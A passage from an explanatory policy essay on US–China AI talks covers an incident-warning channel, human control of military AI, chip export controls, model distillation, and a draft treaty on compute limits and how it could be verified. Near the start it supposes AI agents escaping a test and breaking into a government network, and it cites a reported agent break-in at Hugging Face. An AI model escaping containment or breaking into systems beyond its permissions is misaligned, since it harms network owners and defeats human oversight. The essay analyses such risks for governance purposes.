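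China's State Council published nearly the same sentences a day later (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments have therefore publicly accepted the same two commitments, but these are vague. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel. The White House also didn't define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

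The channel's usefulness will depend on how much the two sides disclose. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese government network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing at first thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered the attack. A call from Washington to say it was an accident wouldn't change that estimate, because Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack. But suppose Washington could produce convincing logs from the company 90% of the time after an accident and only 20% of the time after a deliberate attack. Handing over convincing logs would then lower Beijing's estimate to about 5%. Washington would have to get those logs from the company quickly and be willing to show a rival how one of the best American systems behaves.

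Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

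Exchanging test methods could still make a later limit easier to negotiate. Two governments that test models in the same way would have a common measure for defining the limit, even if they disagreed about where to set it.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

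The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human must always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

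Trump gave a third version on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but adds that nobody has said what the guardrails are or when the two sides will negotiate them.

In September the two governments agreed to establish the warning channel, but it made little visible progress. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other. What it would cover and how it would work were still unclear.

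### Humans in military decisions

Bessent's military agreement is the only result of these talks that would limit how much authority people give AI. It extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That earlier pledge is fairly easy to keep because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does.

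In ordinary combat, each side may gain by taking humans out of decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

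The agreement as Bessent describes it contains no such definition. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target has hardly any influence over the decision, even though he is involved in it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

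Even a precise rule would be hard to enforce. An army could follow it in every exercise, then remove the human approval step with a software update on the first day of a war. The other side would not detect the breach until the fighting had started, too late to deter it. So the rule is likely to hold only where commanders want human approval for their own reasons, such as a fear of hitting their own troops or escalating by accident.

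### Why neither government is slowing down

The Trump administration's main stated reason is China. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He also thinks the technology is "almost completely good" and opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

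In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. This could put China off because, as in the commitment problem Powell described, the United States might not honour the terms once its lead had grown.

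Beijing's reasons are harder to establish. In its public accounts of the summits, it calls for human control and doesn't propose a slower pace, but it doesn't explain why. Xi said in Washington that the two countries have the capability and responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", so he presented development and control as compatible.

Trump has given two accounts of what China wants. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After talking to Xi, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. If the second account is right, China may be open to some kind of limit,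 and the two countries disagree about who should give up what. That still would not show that China was willing to restrain itself, because a country that is behind would happily accept a limit that held back only the leader.

### Chip controls and copied models

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to protect its lead. On 16 November, it extended these controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. By then, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

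The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

These controls apply whatever China does about AI safety, so they give China no reason to hold back. They would work as an incentive only if Washington offered to relax them in return for commitments it could check, for example by inspecting the data centres that received the chips. Washington would then give up part of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

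American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges with its models, roughly 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes a September campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and other long tasks.

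Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around it. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Copiers can also learn from the code a model writes and the steps it takes, which a model that writes software has to show even when its reasoning is hidden.

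### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

A 2026 ChinaTalk analysis argues that Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress. It disputes the common argument against slowing down, which is that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake. The analysis compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. The companies learn from American models' answers and from published techniques, and they can buy training data for much less than American laboratories paid a few months earlier.

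ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The first estimate is based mainly on a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

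The larger number is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past progress suggests that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling corresponds to the same amount of time, each corresponds to about 3.25 months. The table uses this rough estimate to show the effect of a slowdown in which the American laboratories give up part of their computing power and China's stays the same.

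| American computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying wins back half | Lead if copying wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half (8 times) | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut by three quarters (4 times) | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The third column is probably more accurate than the last, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. If so, American laboratories could give up three quarters of their computing power and still be about three months ahead. This fits ChinaTalk's first scenario, in which a rule limits the laboratories' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such a rule, but probably not all of it.

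In ChinaTalk's second scenario, laboratories develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before release. If they wait six more months, Chinese companies also wait six more months for new models to copy, so the real gap stays about the same or widens. But ChinaTalk points out that this would not be pacing. It would do nothing about the danger that worried Amodei most, since a company could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones.

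The weakest part of the analysis is the estimate of how much copying helps. It relies on little evidence, including experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and other estimates vary widely. If the new defences against distillation work, Chinese companies may already be losing much of the help that a slowdown would take away. The link between computing power and months of progress is also estimated from past data, and AI that automates research could change it.

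The calculation also describes a single cut, but a pacing agreement might last for years. If American computing power stayed at today's level and China's doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years. A complete halt would end the lead much sooner. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. That company could reach the frontier by copying, but it would have to do its own research to go further.

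A moderate slowdown by the United States probably would not give China the lead, but a long pause by the United States alone probably would. The United States would therefore lose less by spending a few more months on safety than its government suggests, and China would gain less than it seems by racing while the United States slows down. This makes cooperation easier.

The two governments may not use this room. Ten days before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, where Liao works, published a commentary titled *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026), which added "Don't count them out either". The first warning has held up so far. The best evidence for the second is Trump's promise of joint guardrails, but it has no specifics yet.

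### What a full agreement might contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a much stricter deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

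The draft would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

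To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to reach the banned level, so one hidden group of chips that size is not much of a threat. But it would reach the lower threshold in about a week, and a hundred such groups could reach the banned level in a week if they could exchange data fast enough.

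The parts of this plan differ greatly in how well the two governments could check them today:

| What they would check | Method | Could it work today? |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images and power use | Mostly |
| Newly made chips | Records from the few companies that make them | Mostly, but less well for chips made in China |
| Whether chips train new models or only run old ones | Inspectors with constant physical access | Probably, if both countries let them in |
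| The same, without inspectors on site | Tamper-resistant devices on the chips | Not yet |
| Small or hidden groups of chips | Intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections | Partly |
| Research on better algorithms | Legal bans and whistleblowers | Poorly |

The second row may be the most useful politically. Chip production is still concentrated enough for governments to count the chips, but Scher and colleagues warn that counting will become harder the longer governments wait. American export controls may be making production less concentrated sooner. Trump said of China, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Washington would then have to rely on inspectors or spies to learn how many chips China had.

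Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages. The two governments could begin by declaring their largest data centres and comparing the lists with satellite images, and let in inspectors only if the lists proved accurate. This suits governments that don't trust each other, because one that caught the other lying early on would have lost little. But AI development would continue during the early stages, so they have to be short.

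The draft suggests offering benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure, to countries that refuse to join, and imposing economic sanctions if the benefits don't persuade them. A breach by the United States or China would be much harder to deal with. Sanctions between them would hurt both, and threatening sabotage carries the risks of war described earlier. The other country's remaining option is to leave the agreement and resume development, which deters a breach only if inspectors find it before the cheater is far ahead.

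Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not exist. They also accept that inspections might leak secrets and that the plan would end the American lead, which is what the Trump administration most wants to keep.

### How the states' position differs from the companies'

A treaty needs only two governments, the United States and China, to agree at first, while an agreement among companies needs at least half a dozen. Competition law is not an obstacle to a treaty. More governments may soon have to join, because Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China stop without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

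The two governments deal with each other on many matters besides AI. They have a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Either could answer a small breach of an AI agreement by delaying a tariff cut, without speeding up its own AI development. A company whose rival breaks a promise has fewer mild punishments available.

But no court can force the two governments to keep an agreement. Congress could pass a law that makes OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs, and a judge could fine whichever company broke it, but a treaty between the United States and China lasts only as long as both prefer it to the alternative. Countries also have more at stake, since a company that loses the race may go bankrupt, while a country whose rival gains a decisive lead could lose its ability to defend itself. As in the earlier example, a larger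 prize makes a surprise dash more tempting.

States outlive companies, but their leaders change. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. One Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that anti-China feeling could return in Washington. A new president could therefore be much more or much less willing to make a deal with Beijing.

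Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that such summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. For AI, that would mean officials who know whom to call when an agent escapes, what evidence to send and how soon the other side must answer.
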